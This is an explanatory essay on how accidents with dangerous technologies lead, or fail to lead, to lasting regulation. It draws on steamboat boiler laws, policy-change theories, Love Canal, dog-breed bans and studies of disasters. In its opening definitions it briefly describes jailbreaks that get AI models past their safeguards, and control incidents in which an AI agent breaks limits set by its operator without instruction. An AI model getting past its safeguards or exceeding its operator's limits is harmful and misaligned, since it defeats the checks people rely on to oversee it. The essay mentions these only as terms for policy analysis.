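# How single safety incidents become standing regulation

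## What incidents, near misses and standing regimes are

After an accident with a dangerous technology, a government sometimes sets up a permanent authority to oversee the technology, with inspectors, legal powers and a right to reports from the industry. The authority may still be operating a century later. Other accidents, some of them worse, lead to an inquiry that nobody acts on, a bill that lapses, or nothing. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have incidents too, which raises the questions of when incidents produce lasting oversight and how a company should behave after one.

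### The terms

Writers on technology policy don't agree on what to call such events. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the development of AI, lists "warning shot", "fire alarm", "trigger event" and "Sputnik moment" among the terms, and notes that people use them inconsistently. Most of these terms assume that somebody reacted. Plainer terms describe only what happened, which leaves the reaction to be explained.

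An **incident** is an event in which a technology causes harm or breaks a limit meant to prevent harm, such as a boiler bursting and scalding passengers. A **near miss** is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not, such as an engineer finding a crack in the boiler an hour before departure.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, such as its training to refuse help with weapons. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than one narrow task. Using a jailbreak on a public model breaks a limit meant to prevent harm, so it counts as an incident even if no harm follows. A weakness that the company's own testers find and fix before release is a near miss. In a control incident, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaks limits set by its operator without anyone instructing it to or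 trying to get past its safeguards.

A **standing regime** is a lasting arrangement of rules, an authority with staff and powers, and duties to report to it. Four tests show whether an arrangement deserves the word "standing":

- It has a legal basis, so that ending it takes a deliberate act.
- It has permanent staff and a budget.
- It can compel people to give evidence, submit to inspection or stop operating.
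- It survives after public attention fades.

A public inquiry may have the power to call witnesses, but it disbands once it has reported. A voluntary industry code may last for decades with no one able to enforce it.

### From event to regime

Five stages lie between an incident and a standing regime. People outside the industry have to hear of the event (publicity). Someone with official standing has to establish the cause (diagnosis), and someone has to turn that diagnosis into a specific measure (proposal). A legislature or government then has to give an authority the power to carry out the measure (grant of authority). Finally, the authority has to build routines, records and allies so that it lasts after the alarm that led to it has faded (entrenchment).

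The process can stop at any stage, and the stages do not always come in this order. A proposal may go unused for years until an event creates a chance to adopt it. Political scientists explain that timing with two concepts, focusing events and policy windows. Focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Policy windows are short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.

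The amount of harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how far it gets toward becoming standing regulation. AI Impacts' list includes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused too little harm to measure but reinforced a tightening of safety rules already under way. It also includes the suspicion that the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions, began in a laboratory. As of 2023, that suspicion had led to some efforts to ban one kind of virus research but no significant change of policy.

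### Steamboat boilers, 1824 to 1838

The first American safety regime to pass all four tests grew out of steamboat boiler explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives took up a steamboat safety bill, but other business crowded it out, according to *Administration and “The Democracy”*, Mashaw's (2008) history of early American government. Some states passed their own laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826. These laws covered only travel within each state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them virtually ineffective.

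The steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then funded experiments to find out why boilers exploded. They were run at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, where a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular belief that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst violently with no sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 Bache offered Congress a bill of twenty sections. It specified the metals builders could use and a minimum plate thickness, and it required inspectors to test each boiler at three times its working pressure.

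By 1836 the country had publicity about steamboat explosions, a diagnosis of their causes and a proposal for regulation, but no law. A House committee had drafted its own bill in 1832, and President Jackson had asked for legislation in 1833, both without result. The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, and the House passed it after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing 151 people.

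The U.S. Congress ignored nearly all of Bache's technical advice in its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which became law on 7 July 1838. The Act required federal judges to appoint inspectors "from time to time", on the application of a boat's owner, who then paid each inspector five dollars. The inspector certified that the boilers were "sound and fit for use", which the Act did not define. Otherwise, Congress relied on the courts. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

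In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, reported to the Senate on how this had worked, and Mashaw summarises his findings. Judges often lived far from the ports and did not know the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick an inspector who was ignorant of whatever was wrong with the boat. Boats travelled long distances, so captains could choose the most lenient district, and inspectors competed for the fees. In ten years the government brought 18 prosecutions and won nine convictions, but six of those convicted had their penalties remitted in whole or in part. One of the Act's few firm rules required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have caused explosions.

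The Act of 1838 met only one of the four tests, which was having a legal basis. It created no authority, so it failed the tests of staff, budget and survival.

### The Act of 1852

Explosions continued, and the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* lists seven, with more than 700 deaths, in the eight months before Congress acted again. But death rates and traffic estimates from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the higher figure must include deaths on other waters or rely on inflated newspaper counts.

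No single explosion clearly created steamboat inspection. The Moselle explosion usually gets the credit for the 1838 law, but the Senate had passed its bill before the Moselle left the dock. The 1852 Act followed a run of disasters, a critical official report and a design that had been available for sixteen years. When people speak of the "single" incident behind a regime, they often mean the last of a series. Rising danger does not explain the timing either, since the death rate on the western rivers peaked in 1830, at 1.15 deaths per million person-miles (one person carried one mile), and had fallen to about a tenth of that by 1852. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than any calculation of relative risk.

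The U.S. Congress' amending Act of 30 August 1852 set up a salaried steamboat inspection service. The President, with the Senate's advice, appointed nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year plus travel. Under them, each listed port had an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers, with salaries from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Owners still paid fees, but the money now went to the Treasury, so inspectors earned nothing extra by being lenient. Inspectors could summon witnesses as a court does, refuse a boat its certificate, and suspend or revoke the licences of engineers and pilots. Engineers and pilots had to report any accident that seriously damaged the boat and endangered life, or lose their licences. This duty applied even if nobody was hurt, so it came close to compulsory reporting of near misses.

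The regime started to become entrenched before its main provisions took effect. The supervising inspectors met in Washington in October 1852, and within a week they had divided the country into districts, approved the official forms and issued their first rules. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors suspended pilots who had not sounded their bells and whistles regularly in fog. Insurers came to prefer inspected boats, and some owners of exempt boats asked for inspection anyway.

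The regime still had problems. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained in 1853 that many accidents had happened since the law took effect. In a letter to the same magazine, printed as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer alleged that a new administration had replaced deserving supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing of the business. Up to 1860, Congress passed none of the amendments the board asked for. In 1865, when the regime was twelve years old, the overloaded steamboat Sultana exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people.

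The inspection service outlasted all this and clearly passes the test of survival. The U.S. Congress' *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later version of the law, put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole service at $3,500 a year. The service continued under changing names until 1946, when the Coast Guard permanently took over its functions.

### What happened to deaths

The government reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. Langlois and colleagues rebuilt the record from shipping directories. Multiplying their yearly death rates by their traffic estimates gives about 900 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in 1848–52 and about 230 in 1853–57. This is still a very large fall, though a little smaller than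 the official one.

It is harder to say whether the Act caused this. The table shows the yearly rates from Langlois and colleagues, averaged over the eight years before each law and the eight years after it.

| Western rivers | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first Act | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–46, after the first Act | 9.7 | 74 |
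| 1845–52, before the second Act | 8.7 | 96 |
| 1853–60, after the second Act | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths per mile fell by 71% after the Act of 1852. They also fell by 64% after the Act of 1838, which by every account hardly worked. Travel was getting safer anyway as builders improved boilers and pumps, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts that trend as an effect of the law.

Langlois and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows for the trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats, and tested whether the rate dropped further once a law was in force. They found no measurable effect for 1838. For 1852, their coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale, amount to a cut of about 65% in explosions and 83% in deaths (since e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35 and e^−1.755 ≈ 0.17). They also projected the old trend forward, which gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 without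 the Act, against an actual 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 3.7 against 2.2. On this reading, the Act prevented many deaths in the 1850s, but much of the safety it brought would have arrived later without it.

The two studies differ on what improved safety. Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors, with their power to issue licenses and fill gaps in the law. Langlois and colleagues point to the compulsory pressure test, and suggest that federally funded research may have mattered more than regulation. The record is not really enough to settle this, because the inspectors and the tests were introduced together.

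The Act also exempted tugs and towing boats, and within a year the board asked Congress to include them. Some towing vessels were still exempt from inspection in 1993, when barges under tow struck a railway bridge in Alabama and the train wreck that followed killed 47 people. *In the Shadow of Tragedy* (Rust, 2015) describes the response as some new federal rules and a voluntary safety programme run by the industry's trade association. Later accidents exposed the programme's weaknesses and pushed the industry towards formal Coast Guard inspection, a path much like the one from 1838 to 1852.

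### Kinds of evidence

The steamboat case shows how a regime can come about, but because it ended in one, it cannot show how often incidents do. Anyone who studies only such cases and concludes that incidents lead to regulation is selecting on the outcome.

Theories of policy change supply mechanisms and testable predictions. Studies that count many events, including those that led to no change, can measure how often policy changes, but they have to treat very different events alike. Case histories from aviation, medicine and finance show who wrote the proposal, who opposed it and what powers the new authority had at the start. The record of AI incidents up to December 2026 is the most relevant to the question, but it is too recent to show whether an authority a few months old will survive once attention fades. The best evidence on how a company should behave comes from experiments and field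 studies of organisations that admitted failures. These can isolate the effect of the admission, but mostly in settings very different from AI.

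## Theories of why some incidents change the law

Boiler explosions killed American steamboat passengers for decades, but Congress passed its main safety laws only in 1838 and 1852. Theories that try to explain this kind of timing disagree about what an incident contributes. It might draw attention to a problem, make it possible to pass an existing proposal, start a panic, or provide evidence of how dangerous a technology is. Other theories deal with what happens after the law has passed and most people have stopped thinking about the incident.

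### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland wanted a definition of a focusing event that researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, quotes the definition he published in 1997. Under that definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. That harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community.

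For an incident to change the law, it matters most that policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Officials and companies usually know about a danger before the public does, and can settle among themselves how serious it is. They can't do this when an oil tanker runs aground and everyone sees it on the news. Groups that have wanted a stricter law for years can then point to the event as proof that the existing policy failed. DeLeo and colleagues cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

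If Birkland is right, sudden disasters should move an issue up the agenda in a way that slow harms of similar size do not. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which are all fairly sudden. Covid-19 was a harder test. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that the pandemic did not fit the definition, since it was global, it reached the United States weeks after China reported it, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before the public did. It still took over the agenda. In their model of the years 1995 to 2020, an extra 1.7 million cases in a quarter went with about twice as many entries on emerging diseases in the record of Congress. (They report a rise of almost 70%, from a coefficient of 0.706, but coefficients in this kind of model are normally logarithmic, and e^0.706 ≈ 2.0.)

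A harm can get attention without being a focusing event, and attention does not guarantee prevention. Congress passed eleven Covid-19 laws between March and August 2020. They funded relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. School shootings also get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem.

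With the word "potential", Birkland admits that nobody can tell beforehand which events will have an effect. The word also makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers call an event "focusing" only after seeing the reaction, the label cannot explain the reaction. Researchers disagree even about the pandemic, which *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats as a prime example of a focusing event.

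### Three streams and a policy window

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, gave such events a smaller role. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, which they learn about from statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and disasters. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often for some other purpose. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be. A policy window opens when the three come together, but someone still has to join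 them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They work on a proposal for years and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

If Kingdon's theory is right, the measure a government adopts after an incident should usually be older than the incident. Steamboat inspection fits well, because Bache's bill was sixteen years old when Congress passed the Act of 1852. Repeated cases of officials designing a regime from scratch after an incident would count against the theory.

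A case in which all three streams were ready and nothing happened would also count against Kingdon's theory, but such cases are hard to identify. Congress had a draft steamboat bill and a request from the President by 1833, yet it passed no steamboat law for another five years. A defender of Kingdon can reply that Congress lacked the political will, but if the only sign of will is that a law passes, the theory fits every outcome. Birkland (2018) makes a related complaint that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad, because it included powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as well as disasters.

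### Long stability broken by bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began by asking why most policies stay the same for so long. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small circles of officials, specialists and industry representatives. A circle keeps control of its issue as long as outsiders find the issue technical and dull. Baumgartner and Jones call this shared understanding of an issue its policy image. If critics change the image, for example from an engineering matter to a threat to children, other committees, courts and newspapers take up the issue. Many of these newcomers have no stake in the old arrangement, and each one attracts more. Policy then changes a great deal in a short time, and a new circle forms around the result.

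The theory predicts that most yearly changes in a policy area will be tiny and a few enormous, with fewer moderate ones than in a bell curve. Government budgets fit this pattern, and steady, moderate adjustment would be evidence against the theory. But the pattern does not show which incident will cause a burst of change, or whether a burst needs an incident at all, since a court ruling can also set one off. In Baumgartner and Jones's history of American nuclear power, critics had damaged the industry's image and found new venues in which to challenge it before the accident at Three Mile Island.

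Hunter and Brisbin (2007), in *Panic Policy Making*, argue that some laws come about quickly, with no build-up of conflict or new information. They define panic policy making as the speedy creation of rules in a state of sudden and excessive fear and anger. In their account, news coverage creates an opportunity to legislate within days or months, and legislators barely consider alternatives. They studied bans on dog breeds in Canada and the United States, and avoided selecting cases by outcome by interviewing people both in places that had passed bans and in places that had rejected them.

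### Availability cascades and Love Canal

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a whole society can come to share one such judgement. In an informational cascade, someone who knows little about a chemical hears neighbours call it dangerous and reasonably assumes they know something. In a reputational cascade, someone who has doubts keeps quiet so as not to seem callous. Both make alarming statements more common and expressions of doubt rarer, which gives the next person more reason to believe in the danger. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials or companies who try to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs".

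Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an old canal there. It covered the waste with earth and sold the land to the school board for one dollar. A school and about 200 houses were then built. In 1976 the canal overflowed after years of heavy rain. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

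In June 1978 Love Canal resident Lois Gibbs read the local newspaper's stories and began going door to door. By August the state had declared a health emergency and agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter had also declared an emergency. Governor Carey was running for re-election at the time. In May 1980 the press obtained an unreviewed study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites.

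Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study. In 1982 the EPA reported on 6,000 samples and found "no evidence of environmental contamination", and follow-up studies by the state found no abnormal health trends. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the site was ever a significant risk to anyone. This lack of proof does not show that the site was safe, because a study of a few hundred families can easily miss a modest rise in a rare disease. Their account also relies heavily on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a well-known sceptic of environmental alarms.

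If a cascade is at work, fear should grow with the amount of talk, not the amount of evidence, and should not fall when the evidence collapses. Love Canal fits this prediction: in 1987, years after the reassuring studies, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found a similar indifference to probability in experiments. When they vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay about the same to remove it even when the risk was ten times larger.

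Kuran and Sunstein do not claim that every alarm is a cascade, since millions of people can see a disaster and each independently conclude that the danger is serious. They also accept that campaigns like Gibbs's can do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. But they chose their cases to show overreaction, so the cases cannot show how common it is.

The Superfund law did not originate in panic either. As Kingdon would expect, the EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the news coverage of Love Canal in 1978, which got the law through Congress. The 1989 alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, ended differently. An environmental group estimated the cancer risk to exposed preschool children at about one in 4,200, and apple sales had already collapsed by the time the EPA responded with its own estimate of one in 111,000. The manufacturer stopped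 selling Alar in the United States, which left nothing to regulate before the alarm could lead to any new authority.

### Dangerous dogs and forced choices

Dog attacks are a useful comparison because they are similar everywhere but governments respond to them very differently. In June 1989 a British Home Office minister told Parliament that simply prohibiting the American pit bull terrier was "a non-runner". In May 1991 a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl, Rukhsana Khan. The government announced a ban within days, and the Dangerous Dogs Act became law that summer.

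*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) describes a "forced choice", in which even one dog bite can, under certain political conditions, force ministers to act. What they do still depends on their institutions and on what they already wanted. *Dogs and the Criminology of Control* (Lawson, 2019) describes the conditions in 1991. The government was behind in the polls and had a new Prime Minister, and a prison riot had weakened the Home Secretary. Four days before the attack, opposition members had put down a motion calling for the destruction of fighting breeds. Polls showed that the public wanted both a ban and a register of all dogs. Ministers were not simply following public opinion, since they granted the ban but ignored the register, which they had long opposed.

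Other governments responded differently. In the same month, the Los Angeles Times' *More Crackdowns* reported, Ireland ordered owners to muzzle and leash dangerous dogs, and the German city of Hamburg decided to require permits for fighting dogs, as it did for guns. France later restricted certain breeds, and Spain drew up a list of twelve. Lodge, in *Risk, regulation and crisis*, found that the arguments in the newspapers were similar after food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States, but the regulatory responses differed. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which public alarm alone determines the law.

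Lawson objects that a forced choice does not explain why the attacks of 1991 led to a new law when a long history of similar attacks in Britain had changed nothing. (Lawson lobbies for the RSPCA, an animal charity that now opposes breed bans, though it supported one in 1991.) The same question arises in Germany, where two fatal attacks in one year had different results. Time's *Anger Unleashed* reports that a Rottweiler killed an old woman in March 2000, and that a meeting of state and federal officials in May achieved little. In June two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in a Hamburg schoolyard, and within about a week the interior ministers had agreed to ban the import and breeding of pit bulls and related breeds. They may have acted because the second victim was a child, because it was the second death in four months, or because they had already discussed what to do, and one pair of cases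 cannot show which.

Haste caused legal problems in Germany. *Who Let the Dangerous Dogs Out?* (Haupt, 2006) describes how the Federal Constitutional Court later upheld the import ban but struck down the breeding ban. Haste may also limit what a forced choice can produce, because officials can draft a ban in days, but an inspectorate needs a budget, staff and a design. The British Act created offences and left the police and courts to enforce them.

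### Accidents as signals

Strong reactions to small accidents can be reasonable. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, argued that an accident also works as a signal of future risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and learn nothing new about them from the crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

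Some analysts tried to capture public reaction with a formula that made the social cost of an accident with N deaths proportional to N^α. With α above 1, one accident that kills a hundred people counts for more than a hundred accidents that kill one person each. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, which Slovic co-wrote in 1984, rejected every formula based on deaths alone, partly because they leave out what an accident reveals about the future.

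A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a technology has an unknown yearly accident rate. A gamma distribution can describe the uncertainty with two numbers. The shape, a, acts like a count of past accidents, and b is the number of system-years behind that count (one system-year is one system running for a year). The expected rate is a/b, which becomes (a + k)/(b + t) after k accidents in t further system-years.

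| | Young technology | Mature technology |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and system-years at the start | 1 and 100 | 50 and 5,000 |
| Expected accidents per system-year | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chance of an accident in the next 10 system-years | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Expected rate after one accident in those years | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Expected rate after none | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.03, at the start | 5% | practically zero |
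| The same chance after one accident | 16% | practically zero |

The two technologies start with the same expected accident rate, and an accident is about equally surprising in either. But a single accident raises the estimate by 82% for the young technology, from 1/100 to 2/110, and by less than 2% for the mature one, from 50/5,000 to 51/5,010. The accident also triples the chance that the young technology is at least three times as dangerous as people thought, and that possibility may matter more to a regulator than the average does.

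AI agents look like a less mature technology than an airliner type with decades of service. People may therefore have more to learn from one AI incident than from one crash of such an airliner, and more reason for alarm, even if the crash killed hundreds and the AI incident hurt nobody. The crash would still be the greater loss. A crash of a newly introduced aircraft could be as informative as an AI incident.

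The conclusion depends on the starting numbers. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as ordinary software, with decades of relevant experience behind it, would start near the mature column and hardly react to an incident. Much of the disagreement about early AI incidents is about which column to use, which the formula can't determine.

The model's other assumptions can make it overstate or understate the danger. It assumes a constant accident rate, but AI companies replace their AI models every few months. A good safety record with an old AI model may therefore offer little reassurance about a new one, and an accident with a retired AI model may be weak evidence about its successor. Companies also repair the fault that caused an accident, so the old rate may overstate the future danger. The model treats accidents as independent, but thousands of copies of one AI model share the same flaws and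 can fail together. It also assumes that people hear of every accident. If a company looks harder for accidents or publishes more of them, the count rises even though nothing has become more dangerous.

The model also gives a way to distinguish learning from panic, because people who are learning should become less alarmed as evidence of safety builds up. In the example, 90 more system-years without an accident would bring the young technology's rate back to 0.010, since 2/200 = 1/100. Alarm over toxic waste did not fade in this way after Love Canal.

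### Why some measures last

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs studied how wars and depressions enlarged the American government. He found a ratchet effect, in which the government took new powers in each crisis and gave up some of them afterwards, but remained larger than it would have been without the crisis. By then, agencies had staff, people had arranged their affairs around the new rules, and citizens had got used to the powers. Officials could also copy the powers in the next emergency, as when the War Finance Corporation of the First World War became the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the Depression.

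The American government was growing anyway, so larger powers after a crisis than before it are only weak evidence for Higgs's claim. The claim would fail if those powers returned to their pre-crisis trend.

Britain's dog law has worked much like a ratchet. In 1997 Parliament let courts spare banned dogs that posed no danger, but it kept the ban, and in 2023 the government extended the ban to a fifth type of dog, as the RSPCA's *Taking the lead* notes. Congress did not scale back Superfund even that much. It added $6.9 billion in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990, bringing the total to $13.6 billion.

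A second theory holds that regulatory regimes last when they create their own supporters. Cleanup contractors had an interest in Superfund, as did towns still waiting for their sites to be cleaned. Insurers and some boat owners supported steamboat inspection. If this theory is right, an authority that benefits only the general public should be fragile, because the public is unorganised and soon loses interest. Evidence that many authorities survive without organised supporters would count against the theory.

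Anthony Downs described that loss of interest in 1972. An event causes "alarmed discovery" of a problem, people gradually realise what solving it would cost, and concern declines. The regulated industry keeps paying attention because it bears the costs every day. It can press for smaller budgets, friendlier appointments and fewer inspections long after press coverage ends. The law professors Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about what happens to rules made after financial crises. Romano worries that hasty rules will last, while Coffee worries that lobbying will weaken good ones.

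A statute may stay in force while its enforcement fades or, as with the steamboat Act of 1838, never properly starts.

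## How often incidents change policy

Many safety agencies trace their founding to a disaster, but that doesn't show how often disasters lead to agencies. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 serious incidents happen over a century and 20 of them lead to a new agency, while governments found another five agencies for unrelated reasons. A historian who studies all 25 agencies will find that 80% of them (20 of 25) trace back to an incident. But the chance that a given incident leads to an agency is only 2% (20 of 1,000). People who look only at existing agencies are selecting on the outcome, so they overestimate that chance.

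Measuring how much difference incidents make requires comparing the 2% of serious incidents that led to a new agency with how often agencies are created when nothing has gone wrong. If the other five agencies were created over 1,000 comparable periods without an incident, the chance in each period was 0.5%, so an incident made a new agency four times as likely. The 2% also depends on which incidents count as serious. Adding 9,000 near misses that led to no new agency would reduce it to 0.2%.

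No large count of this kind seems to exist for technological accidents. The largest studies cover floods, storms and earthquakes, for which researchers have an international database going back decades.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether countries that suffer unusually bad disasters then do more to prepare for the next ones. They measured policy with the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 United Nations plan under which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. For each country, they subtracted the average score for 2007–11 from the average for 2011–15. They compared this change with the number of disasters in 2007–11 and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses, each divided by the country's own long-run average. These measures of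 exposure drew on 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, but the comparison covers only 85 countries.

The relationship between countries' exposure to disasters and their progress on policy was very weak and slightly negative. This held for all four measures of exposure, and after adjusting for national income, starting scores and type of hazard. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. Anyone who looked only at the badly hit countries would have seen policy improve in many of them and might have credited the disasters.

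Countries varied widely. Chile and Japan both had losses several times their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain, but Japan's did not change, even though the 2011 earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. The largest gain was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

Japan's zero is also a reason to doubt the measure. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a new independent authority in 2012, but the score did not reflect it. An average over 22 activities, graded by the officials responsible for them, can easily miss one large reform. The study is good evidence that bad years do not lead to broad improvements in disaster planning, but much weaker evidence about whether a single shocking event can produce a new authority. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*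 (2021), Nohrstedt attributes some of the variation to the political crisis that follows the emergency, when people start to question the decision makers.

*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), a later study with finer data, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. The number of deaths generally made no difference to how many measures a city took. Higher economic losses were associated with more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit. The researchers suggest that costly disasters may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have less influence. Wealth could also explain much of this link, since nearly all the cities in the most stable countries were in rich ones,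 which have more to lose and more capacity to act. Any learning was narrow, since cities that had more disasters took fewer measures against hazards they had not experienced.

Studies of climate policy have also found little effect. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters between 1990 and 2018 led to reforms to limit climate change. According to a Concordia University summary, *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), he looked for reforms within three years of each shock and did not find even relatively easy ones, such as new funding. Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024), in *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action*, found no shift in political attention to environmental policy after extreme weather in nine European countries.

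Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, argue that a severe disaster can even slow reform. After a series of storms hit Western Europe in 1990, the countries with the most damage relative to the size of their economies had the largest rise in concern about global warming but the smallest increase in climate laws. They attribute this to rebuilding, which takes the money and attention that new policy would need. They present the storms as an illustration of their model, not as proof. That seems right, because they had data for only a few countries, and tiny Luxembourg had both the worst relative damage and no increase in laws.

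Climate law is a hard test for any theory of focusing events because a country can't protect itself from storms by cutting its own emissions. A government that tightens reactor inspections, by contrast, can expect some benefit at home.

Short study periods also miss slow effects. *The transformative potential of disasters* (Nohrstedt, 2022) describes a "lagged" path, in which experience builds up over several disasters before policy changes. Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977 partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971. A study with a three-year window would record both earthquakes, and most of the steamboat explosions before 1852, as having failed to change policy.

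The most common official response to a disaster may be a review. In *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?*, Kirk, Ricart and colleagues (2025) examined 99 papers on disasters that damaged farming, forestry or fishing, nearly all in developed countries. They found many policy reviews and few new laws. Floods in Britain in 2007 led to an official review and then to the Flood and Water Management Act of 2010. After a flood in the Australian state of Victoria, authorities reviewed their policies, but no level of government changed anything. A published review can look like reform even when policy stays the same. Official reports can "devolve into mere fantasy rhetoric", according to a Scholars Strategy Network brief based on Birkland's work.

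Sometimes a government does little because an earlier one has already acted. Kirk and colleagues cite the American droughts of the 1950s, which were more severe than the Dust Bowl of the 1930s but led to no major new law. Farm programmes from the 1930s were still reducing the damage, and the Eisenhower administration was more worried about crop surpluses. If responses were measured by counting new laws, this case would be recorded as a failure to respond, even though the older laws were partly working.

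### How technological accidents differ

The results for natural hazards probably understate how often technological accidents change policy. After a hurricane, the most urgent demand is for relief. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes how residents and officials concentrate on rebuilding and lose interest in prevention just when building differently would be easiest. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for reducing future damage received less than 2% of what the American government spent on general disaster relief. By law, that money was available only after a disaster. Most technological accidents cost much less to repair, so relief competes less with prevention.

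Man-made disasters leave someone to blame. A reactor or an airliner has an operator, a manufacturer and often a regulator, and investigators can usually find a fault that somebody could have prevented. Galanis and colleagues cite Birkland's conclusion that natural disasters lead to policy learning less reliably than man-made events do.

Birkland found differences even among natural hazards. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he compared what witnesses talked about in congressional hearings on earthquakes and hurricanes. In hurricane hearings they talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not a particular storm had prompted the hearing. In earthquake hearings they also talked mainly about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but at other times they talked about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. That programme gave specialists something specific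 to defend and extend between disasters, as one would expect from Kingdon's theory.

Commercial aviation is at the other extreme from hurricanes. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, the opening chapter of Cobb and Primo's *The Plane Truth* (2003), describes how crashes get attention out of proportion to the deaths they cause. It cites a calculation that in 1988–89 the New York Times gave plane crashes 8,000 times as much coverage per death as cancer. Crashes attract reporters because they involve victims, a mystery and possible villains. Passengers have no control over the aircraft, so they want an explanation before they fly again. Cobb and Primo expect coverage of a disaster to last longest when its cause is unclear or when a prominent person may be at fault.

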